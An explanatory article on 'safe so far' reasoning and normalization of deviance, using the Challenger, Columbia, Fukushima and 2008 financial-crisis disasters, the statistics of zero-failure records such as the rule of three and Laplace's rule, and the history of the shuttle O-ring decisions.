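# Normalization of deviance and "safe so far" reasoning before technological disasters

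## The argument from a safe record and four disasters

The argument from a safe record, also called "safe so far" reasoning, is the inference that a system is safe because it has operated without disaster. People make it about cars, medicines, bridges, banks and power stations, often without noticing that they are making an argument. Investigators have found it, or something close to it, in the history of several large disasters, including the losses of the American space shuttles Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003), the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan (2011) and the financial crisis of 2008. Official bodies examined all four at length and described in detail the thinking that preceded them.

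A related idea is normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which an organization comes to accept, step by step, results that break its own earlier standard. The argument from a safe record is an inference one person can make in a minute, whereas this process takes an organization months or years.

### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs:

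1. The system has run N times, or for T years.
2. In that time no disaster occurred.
3. The next use will be like the past ones.
4. So the next use is safe.

For example, a homeowner may have burned wood in the same stove for twenty winters without ever sweeping the chimney or having a fire. The homeowner lights the stove again in the twenty-first winter, assuming it will be like the others. Here T is twenty years and the disaster would be a chimney fire.

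N and T stand for whatever the record counts, such as a spacecraft's number of flights or the time since a nuclear plant started up. A bank that lends on houses may count the years in which nearly all its borrowers kept paying. "Disaster" must also be defined, since it may mean the death of a crew, a release of radioactive material or the collapse of a firm. The record depends on this definition. If only the loss of the vehicle is a disaster, a flight that comes home with damaged parts is a flight without disaster. Speakers often leave out the premise that the next use will be like the past ones. "We have always done it this way and nothing has ever happened" covers the first two steps, and the listener supplies the third.

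The inference can affect behavior even if no one puts it into words. In the speech *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, mentioned drivers who slow down after witnessing an accident and speed up again as the memory fades. Haldane also mentioned people who buy too little insurance against earthquakes and floods, which are rare.

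The argument may concern a whole system or a single known fault in it. The physicist Richard Feynman described the second kind in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. Before each shuttle flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a formal meeting to decide whether the vehicle was fit to launch. Reviewers often accepted the argument that "the same risk was flown before without failure" as a reason to accept that risk again. Here N is the number of flights that launched with the fault and returned, and the conclusion is that the fault need not stop the next flight.

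The argument from a safe record may also be about a class of systems, such as narrow AI. A narrow AI system, such as a chess program or a junk mail filter, is built for one task or a small set of tasks, however well it performs them. Some people cite the record of such systems as a reason to exempt them from limits on AI.

### Hazard, anomaly, near miss, accepted risk

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. The tar that wood smoke leaves in an unswept chimney is a hazard all year round, and it remains one however many winters pass without a fire. Some safety specialists reserve the word "threat" for hazards that come from outside, as the UK National Fire Chiefs Council's *Glossary of risk-related terms* does. In this usage, a tsunami is a threat to a power station, while a weak joint in a rocket is a hazard but not a threat, because it is part of the rocket.

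An *anomaly* is a result outside what the design or the model predicted, whether or not it did harm. If a new car pulls to the left whenever the driver brakes, the pull is an anomaly even if the car stops safely, because its makers did not design it to pull. The definition depends on what people expected beforehand, so the same pull might not be an anomaly in a car with forty-year-old brakes.

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, because of luck or a remaining safeguard. If a driver glances at a phone, runs a red light and finds the cross street empty, luck has prevented a crash. If another car is coming and its driver brakes in time, a safeguard has worked. Some events are both anomalies and near misses, but many are only one. Running the red light is not a departure from prediction, because drivers are known to do it, and the car that pulls to the left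 may never come close to hitting anything.

An *accepted risk* is a known hazard that an organization has formally decided to live with. For example, the owners of an apartment building learn from a survey that the wiring on the upper floors is below the current standard. They vote to leave it alone until they have paid for a new roof, and the secretary records the vote in the minutes. The wiring is now an accepted risk, although its condition has not changed. The related term "tolerable risk", in the NFCC glossary, means a level of risk that society expects people to bear in exchange for the benefits of an activity. An organization can accept a risk that the people exposed to it would not find tolerable, and the upstairs tenants, who had no vote, might well find the wiring intolerable.

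### The four disasters

**Challenger, 1986.** The space shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft whose crew rode in a winged orbiter. At launch the orbiter was attached to the side of a large external tank of liquid fuel, with a solid-fuel booster rocket on either side of the tank. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The failure began in a joint near the bottom of the right booster, where two rubber O-rings sealed the gap between two steel segments. At ignition, pressure inside a booster forces the walls of such a joint slightly apart, and the rubber has to spring back into shape fast enough to keep the gap closed. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at the next coldest launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *The Cause of the Accident*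 (1986) that a compressed ring is five times more responsive at 75 degrees than at 30, and judged that the cold rings probably did not follow the gap as it opened. Smoke puffed out of the joint within the first three seconds. A flame was visible there at about 58 seconds, and the leak then weakened or pierced the external tank, causing the vehicle to break apart. The Commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to temperature and several other factors, including wear from repeated use.

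**Columbia, 2003.** Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the reinforced carbon panels that protected the front edge of the left wing from heat. Columbia flew its mission with the damaged wing. When it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, 2003, superheated air entered the breach and melted the aluminum inside until the wing failed and the orbiter broke up. All seven crew members died. Two more people died in a helicopter crash during the search for debris, which involved more than 25,000 people across the western United States.

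In both shuttle cases, NASA relied on the success of earlier flights that had been damaged but had returned their crews safely. Hot gas had burned O-rings on flights before Challenger, and foam had struck orbiters on flights before Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed "reliance on past success" among the NASA habits that were harmful to safety.

**Fukushima, 2011.** On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the northeast coast of Japan cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three of its six reactors were operating, and all three shut down automatically, as designed. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the reactors still needed electricity for cooling pumps and controls. Emergency generators on the site supplied it until a tsunami about 15 meters high flooded the plant, whose original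 design had allowed for 3.1 meters, and knocked out most of the remaining power. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes what followed. Fuel melted in all three reactors, and the containment vessels, the last physical barrier around the fuel, failed. Hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings. Radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Many still could not return four years later. Separately from the plant accident, the earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people along the coast.

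The past success here was that no great tsunami had reached the site in the plant's lifetime, and the written records its designers consulted listed none for that stretch of coast.

**The financial crisis of 2008.** In the years before the crisis, American lenders made large numbers of subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Financial firms pooled the loans and sold shares in the pools, called mortgage-backed securities, to banks and funds around the world. Many buyers had borrowed heavily to buy them, and many relied on the high grades that credit rating agencies had given them. When the housing bubble burst, the securities lost hundreds of billions of dollars. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the insurer American International Group nearly did. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), the official US inquiry, firms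 could no longer tell which of their trading partners were sound, so the credit markets seized up and the economy fell into a deep recession. The American Library Association's notice of *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* says the inquiry put the losses at 26 million workers unemployed or underemployed, four million home foreclosures and $11 trillion of personal wealth gone.

Lenders and investors had relied on loss data from calm years. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, until 2006, told a committee of Congress in October 2008 that few subprime borrowers defaulted and losses were minimal while house prices rose (*Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*). He added that the data in the firms' risk models generally covered only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria".

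## What a run without disaster can prove

A run of uses without disaster is evidence about the next use. If every use carries the same unknown chance p of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of getting through one use is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record makes large values of p hard to believe, because a system with a large p would probably have failed by now, but it does not determine p exactly.

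### The rule of three

By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p for which a clean record of length n would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean uses, 3/n is the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for p, since any higher rate would have produced such a record less than one time in twenty. The interval alone doesn't show a 95 percent chance that p is below 3/n, because that would also require a judgment about p from before the record began.

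Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients can exclude a death rate above 5 percent, but cannot show that the rate is lower than that, as a patient might reasonably hope.

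Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The rule gives a bound of 3/24, or 12.5 percent, and the exact equation gives 11.7 percent. On that evidence alone, NASA could not exclude a loss rate of one flight in nine. The shuttle then made 87 flights without a loss between Challenger and Columbia, which gives a bound of about 3.4 percent, or one flight in 29. To support a loss rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would have taken 60,000 years at the early 1980s pace of roughly five flights a year.

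The same formula gives the chance of a clean record at any supposed rate. If the true rate of loss had been 1 in 100, the chance of 24 clean flights would have been 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been over 99.9 percent. The record was likely at either rate, so it is weak evidence for one over the other. Someone who thought the two rates equally probable before the first launch should have favored the lower one by only 56 to 44 after 24 successes. A loss is much stronger evidence, because it is a thousand times more likely at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 100,000. After the loss on the 25th flight, the same person should have favored the higher rate by nearly 800 to 1.

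### Estimates of the shuttle's risk

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

A third estimate came from the history of other rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Because some of those were early flights of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable. Each shuttle flew with two such rockets, which roughly doubles the risk per flight. Even at 1 in 50 per rocket, the chance of 24 flights without a booster failure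 would be about 38 percent, so the shuttle's record did not contradict the worse record of other rockets.

NASA officials answered that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle had a crew, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." They disagreed with Ullian about the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the rate for a new one. The officials had a point, since engineers take more care over crewed vehicles, and care lowers failure rates. But the United States had made only a few dozen crewed flights, and by the rule of three a few dozen successes cannot support a failure rate anywhere near as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman also noticed that the officials rejected historical failure rates but then cited NASA's historical success.

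Feynman made a similar estimate for the shuttle's main engines, which burned liquid fuel and worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. In about 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, they had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of the running time and three in the second, so the engineers were fixing problems. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission needed about 500 seconds, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known faults that engineers had not yet solved. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated the total risk at 1 in 10,000, and those at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300. The managers to whom the Marshall engineers reported also used 1 in 100,000 for the engines.

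Decades later, NASA estimated the risk of earlier shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's current risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents, to earlier points in the program. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the results, which include a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites slightly worse odds from Florida Today's report on the study, which gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. On these figures, the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten, and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand.

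Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. It fell in steps after the accidents, once NASA knew what to fix, and it sometimes rose. Benjamin and colleagues trace one rise to the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank in order to comply with a workplace safety directive. Debris then struck the orbiter more often, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent. The successful flights since Challenger had all added to the shuttle's safety record, but many of them had used different foam.

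The people who built the model behind these retrospective figures already knew which two things had gone wrong. At a risk of 1 in 10, the chance of 24 clean flights in a row is only 8 percent, so either NASA was lucky before Challenger or the figure is somewhat high. But NASA's studies at the time show how easily analysts miss failures that have not happened yet. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed study just before Challenger's last flight would have underestimated the risk about fivefold, mainly because it would have missed what the two accidents later revealed. Williams, Ross and Nieberding note in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that studies made after the Challenger accident were still many times too favorable.

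In January 1986, anyone could have calculated from the flight count that the upper bound on the risk was about 12 percent, so the record did not exclude a risk of 1 in 10. John Shannon, the shuttle program manager, later told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, which may be true of the exact figure.

### Laplace's rule and the starting opinion

The rule of three gives an upper bound, and a person deciding whether to fly may prefer a best estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a method in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). Laplace began by supposing that the unknown probability might equally well have any value from zero to one. Each value then gets a weight according to how probable it makes the observed record, and the weighted average is the chance of success next time. For a record of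 n successes and no failures, the weight of a failure rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average works out as

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after n successes in n trials is (n+1)/(n+2). Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days, all with a sunrise, and put the odds of another the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. For a shuttle with 24 clean flights, the rule gives a 25/26 chance that the 25th will succeed and a 1 in 26 chance that it will be lost.

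That answer depends heavily on where Laplace started. A starting opinion is now called a prior, and methods that combine a prior with data are called Bayesian. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, which work like an imaginary earlier record. Someone with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) reasons as though they had already seen *a* disasters in *a* + *b* uses. After *n* more uses without disaster, they estimate the probability of disaster on the next use as *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1). Another common choice for expressing ignorance, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(½, ½). The NASA engineers and managers did not state their views in this form, but the table shows how those views would have changed if they had.

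| Starting opinion | Imaginary earlier record | Chance of losing the first flight | Chance of losing the 25th, after 24 clean flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 loss in 2 flights | 1 in 2 | 1 in 26 |
| Jeffreys | half a loss in 1 flight | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 |
| Engineers' estimate | 1 loss in 100 flights | 1 in 100 | 1 in 124 |
| Managers' estimate | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,024 |

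The 24 flights change Laplace's estimate greatly but barely change the managers' estimate. Someone who held the managers' view this firmly would still put the risk at only about 1 in 50,000 after the Challenger accident. If NASA's managers had good grounds for 1 in 100,000, those grounds must have come from something other than the flights, such as a thorough understanding of the machine.

The priors in the first two rows are both meant to express ignorance, yet one gives nearly twice the risk of the other. Winkler and colleagues found similar disagreement in a medical example. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent, and the old agent was known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's rate.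 Bayesian upper limits from various ignorance priors ran from 1.8 percent down to almost zero. Winkler and colleagues preferred a prior centered on the old agent's risk, which gave an upper limit of 0.11 percent and a best estimate of 0.022 percent.

They also had a personal reason to distrust bounds that look cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the rate of false alarms was at most 3 in 13,000. Because the disorder affected only about one baby in 250,000, that rate would make her chance of having the disorder less than 2 percent. With a prior based on what experts knew of the test, the chance was 5.3 percent. The "cautious" bound made the illness look about a third as likely, because the more often a test gives false alarms, the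 more likely a baby who tests positive is to be healthy.

Other critics find the rule too pessimistic for general use. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when an analyst multiplies several such bounds. Regulators recommend the rule for drug safety, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate how common a side effect is when no trial patient had it. Both objections are fair if the bound is used as an estimate, but they do not apply here, where it is used to identify claims that a clean record is too short to support.

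### What the formulas assume

Laplace's rule and the rule of three both treat the record as repeated trials of the same thing. For them to work, the system and the conditions have to stay the same from one use to the next, the trials have to be independent, and someone has to notice the failures. Laplace wrote that in a game of heads and tails where the players change the coin at each throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future."

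Shuttle flights met none of these conditions fully. NASA kept changing the vehicle, including its foam. Challenger's last launch took place in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch. The flights were also not fully independent, because they shared the same design faults. If a fault appears only in the cold, 24 launches in mild weather provide little more evidence about it than one would.

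Failures can go unnoticed, so when researchers report that a drug caused "no serious adverse effects", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how hard they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A two-week trial may miss an effect that takes a year to appear. NASA lost the boosters of the shuttle's fourth flight at sea, so nobody ever inspected their joints. The shuttle landed safely, but the condition of the O-rings on that flight is unknown.

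Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives a well-known example of a misleading record. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. A chicken that used Laplace's rule would be most confident on the last morning. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the rule assumes independent trials with a fixed risk, and the man was feeding the chicken in order to eat it. The chicken needed to know the man's plans, which more mornings of feeding would not have revealed. Such knowledge can also be reassuring. Laplace thought the odds that the sun would rise were "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

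A clean record poses a further problem for disasters that would kill everyone who might record them, such as very large asteroid impacts. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people's own survival biases their estimates of the risk of such events. On this view, survivors will always find a past without a fatal impact, whatever the true risk, so their clean record cannot favor a low risk over a high one.

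The reply is that survivors should also count their own survival as evidence. The chance that anyone is left to look back is again (1 − p)ⁿ, which is greater when p is small, so the ordinary calculation still applies. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after a large firing squad has fired. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers still disagree about whether one's own existence can serve as evidence in this way. The question does not arise for the shuttle, because people outside the crew were alive to record the losses.

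### Very low failure rates

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very long time, even when a record meets every assumption. Two 1993 papers showed this for software that people's lives depend on, such as airliner control programs. A common target for such systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot confirm this in any practical time. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running at once would still need 340 years. Separate teams can write several versions of the program so that if one fails, another can take over. But this helps only if the versions do not fail together, and Butler and Finelli found that showing this would also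 take far too much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If someone starts with almost no opinion about a program, and it runs for a thousand hours without failure, they should give it about an even chance of running for another thousand. Similarly, by Laplace's rule, after 24 clean shuttle flights the chance that the next 25 would all be clean was exactly one half. So a clean record supports confidence only about a future period roughly as long as the record, or shorter. To claim much more, an engineer needs other evidence, such as a simple design and parts whose behavior is well understood.

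### Counting damage instead of disasters

Feynman thought NASA had other evidence. If the shuttle's true failure rate had been 1 in 100,000, its flights would have been a string of perfect successes, from which nobody could calculate an exact rate. If the rate was much higher, "troubles, near failures, and possible actual failures" would appear within a reasonable number of trials. The shuttle had already had troubles, including damage to the O-rings in its booster joints, and troubles happen often enough to be counted.

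In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley counted damaged joints on the 23 flights before the Challenger disaster whose boosters NASA had recovered. Each flight had six field joints, which workers put together at the launch site, so there were 138 chances for damage instead of 23. Simonoff's (1999) data for these flights show nine damaged field joints on seven flights. The temperatures for those seven flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no very obvious pattern.

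The link between temperature and damage appears when the undamaged flights are included. All 16 of them launched at 66°F or warmer. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.4 percent. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen from the same data. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* prints the plots with and without the undamaged flights one above the other.

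Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some measured quantity. If q is the chance of damage to one joint and t is the temperature, the method assumes that

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + βt

and finds the values of α and β that make the observed damage most probable. A negative β means more damage in the cold. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They then estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, the joint temperature forecast for Challenger's launch, and put it at 13 percent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have brought it down to about 2 percent. The count of disasters, which was zero, could not have told a cold launch from a warm one.

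The calculation's weak point is that it extrapolates from 53°F, the coldest joint on any earlier flight, to 31°F. Another curve that fitted the known flights just as well could give a different answer there. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) made a similar calculation and estimated a 95 percent chance that any given main O-ring would erode at 31°F, with a 90 percent interval from 50 to 100 percent.

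Erosion alone would not destroy the shuttle, so the National Research Council multiplied in the probabilities of the steps that had to follow. Hot gas had got past the main ring in about 29 percent of the cases where the main ring eroded. When both had happened, the backup ring had eroded in two cases out of seven. There was no figure for the chance that an eroded backup ring would fail altogether, because none ever had. If an engineer guessed 25 percent, the chance of losing a joint somewhere on the vehicle came to about 11 percent, with an interval from 1 to 12 percent. The council offered this only as an illustration of the method.

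Another objection, which has some force, is that both analyses were done after the accident, when everyone knew that the cold was worth examining. But the National Research Council also tested a rival explanation, the air pressure that technicians used to check the joints for leaks, and found that it had no significant effect on erosion in the field joints. Engineers had also raised concerns about the cold the night before the launch, using data from most of the same flights.

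## Normalization of deviance: the O-rings before Challenger

NASA and its contractor first found O-ring damage after a flight in 1981, more than four years before the Challenger accident. Their reviewers discussed the damage repeatedly but kept approving launches. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years working out why. She published her explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and described how she had reached it in *Theorizing disaster* (2004).

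### The concept and its five steps

Vaughan uses "normalization" for something a group does in its official decisions, so an engineer who privately stops worrying has not normalized anything in this sense. Vaughan (1997) explained the term in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for wildland firefighters. The people who assessed the boosters would first see a result as a signal of potential danger because the design had not performed as predicted. After considering it, they would reinterpret the same result as acceptable and no longer deviant. "Deviance" here means the anomaly in the part, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

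Vaughan found the same sequence of decisions before launch after launch:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. The group officially acknowledges the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The group officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle launches.

If the shuttle came back, the acceptance in step 4 became a precedent. At the next review, engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. One manager told Vaughan that "you can't go back" after accepting a first anomaly.

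The cycle includes the argument from a safe record, because a successful flight turns an acceptance into a precedent. Step 3 also includes real engineering analysis, which made the conclusion far more persuasive to the people involved than a count of flights alone would have been.

### Joint rotation

In 1973, NASA chose Thiokol, a Utah company, to build the boosters, largely because of cost. Thiokol adapted the joint from an Air Force rocket, the Titan III. The Titan joint had one O-ring and insulation that fitted tightly enough to keep most of the hot gas away from it. Thiokol's joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary one as a backup, with only putty in front of them. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*, so the original standard allowed no damage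 to them.

In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a steel booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The two metal parts of the joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch, although Thiokol's analysts had predicted that they would bend toward each other and squeeze the O-rings harder. Engineers came to call this effect joint rotation. Thiokol reported the result to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, but did not think it would cause significant problems.

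Some engineers at Marshall disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed, warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure." The Commission found no reply to either. NASA eventually responded by fitting larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tighten the joint, and a review committee certified the motor in September 1980.

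Two months later NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. The 1 meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant that it had a backup, the second O-ring. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After further tests in 1982, Marshall dropped the R. NASA's rules required a backup in such systems, so the program needed a waiver, which Michael Weeks signed in March 1983, days before the next launch. He recalled that people in the program thought the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work unless the parts of a joint fit badly.

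### Erosion becomes acceptable

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring about a quarter of an inch thick. No recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion on the primary ring of a field joint. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight, so the official acknowledgement in Vaughan's cycle barely took place this first time.

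The whole cycle took place in 1984. In February, flight 41-B returned with O-ring erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, which connects the motor case to the exhaust nozzle and also had two O-rings. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall gave it a number. Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, far above the pressure in a burning motor. The difference was 0.005 inch, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. On March 30 the top-level reviewers approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion might occur. It launched a week later and returned with signs of heat on another field-joint ring.

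Thiokol traced the erosion to small holes in the putty, which focused the gas on one spot. Technicians made some of those holes when they checked for leaks. After assembling a joint, they pumped air between the rings, and at high pressure the air blew through the putty. NASA had raised the pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a ring that was not sealing. As the pressure on the nozzle joints went up in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. The National Research Council's analysis found no such link in the field joints, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed under questioning that the leak check was one cause of the holes. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure, accepting more erosion in exchange for a better test.

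The next signal came on January 24, 1985, when flight 51-C launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat marked a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found that the grease between the rings was jet black along 110 degrees of the circumference in one joint and 80 degrees in the other. This was more serious than a jet of gas burning a pit in a ring that had already sealed, because gas flowing past an unsealed ring removes rubber much faster. Boisjoly described a race between the sealing and the erosion.

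In February, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the leak more likely, that the next flight might behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." An 18-page briefing went to the next level of review, but only one page reached the top level, and it didn't mention temperature. That page justified acceptance by limited exposure and by redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped claiming for this joint in 1982. It also cited the 1984 review for flight 41-C, so the earlier acceptance had become a reason for the new one.

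### A result outside the model

O-ring erosion on Flight 51-B, in April 1985, exceeded the calculated maximum. When Thiokol took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints in June, it found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inch. Thiokol had by then lowered its calculated maximum from 0.090 to 0.070 inch, so the primary ring's loss was almost two and a half times the latest prediction. Mulloy told the Commission that the 0.090 figure applied only if the primary ring sealed, which meant that the limit reviewers had relied on left out the worst case.

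Engineers blamed the leak check, which had used only 100 pounds per square inch on that joint. At that pressure, putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so they raised the pressure to 200 on later nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy replied that the field joints already had the stronger check. His explanation may well have been right about the nozzle, but it left the field-joint calculation in place.

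In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters. Under Marshall's rules, an open problem in a critical part constrained launches until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every later flight, six of them before Challenger. In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol asked to have the problem closed, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry dated January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, marked the problem closed, which Mulloy called an error.

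The cold had also led Thiokol to test how quickly the rubber sprang back. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol estimated that a secondary ring that had not sealed within about a third of a second of ignition had only a slight chance of doing so. Gas pressure also pushes a ring into the gap, so a ring that lost contact in the test would not necessarily leak in flight, and shuttles had flown safely at 75°F. But the test concerned the secondary ring, and reviewers were accepting damage to the primary ring partly because they trusted the secondary.

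On July 31, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a field joint might fail as the nozzle joint had, and that the outcome would then be "a jump ball." On August 19, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but recommended that flights continue. The Commission judged that headquarters had learned enough from the briefing to require a fix before the next flight.

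### The "safety factor of three"

Officials were reassured by the shallow erosion in the field joints. On flight 51-C, gas had eroded the ring about one-third of the way to its center, and in an experiment engineers had needed to cut all the way to the center before a ring failed. The officials called this a safety factor of three.

Feynman thought NASA officials had misunderstood the term "safety factor." An engineer may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load without any beam cracking or bending permanently, to allow for heavier traffic than planned or hidden flaws in the steel. If the ordinary load then cracks a beam one-third of the way through, the bridge is still standing, but its safety factor is not three. The design has already failed because no beam was supposed to crack, and the engineers do not know why the crack stopped where it did. The O-rings were likewise never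 meant to erode, and the erosion showed that the designers did not understand the joint.

The ratio of observed damage to fatal damage is informative if engineers know what makes the damage vary, but here they did not. Thiokol's model assumed that erosion depth depended on the heat of the gas raised to the power 0.58, which analysts had chosen because it fitted measurements on a similar material. Some of those measurements were twice the value on the fitted curve, and others were half. Feynman argued that this scatter alone meant that erosion twice as deep as predicted would be unsurprising. Doubling Thiokol's 0.090-inch maximum gives 0.180 inches, nearly twice the depth at which the laboratory ring had held. Thiokol considered its maximum conservative, so doubling it may overstate the possible erosion, although the nozzle ring on 51-B lost almost 0.180 inches by another mechanism.

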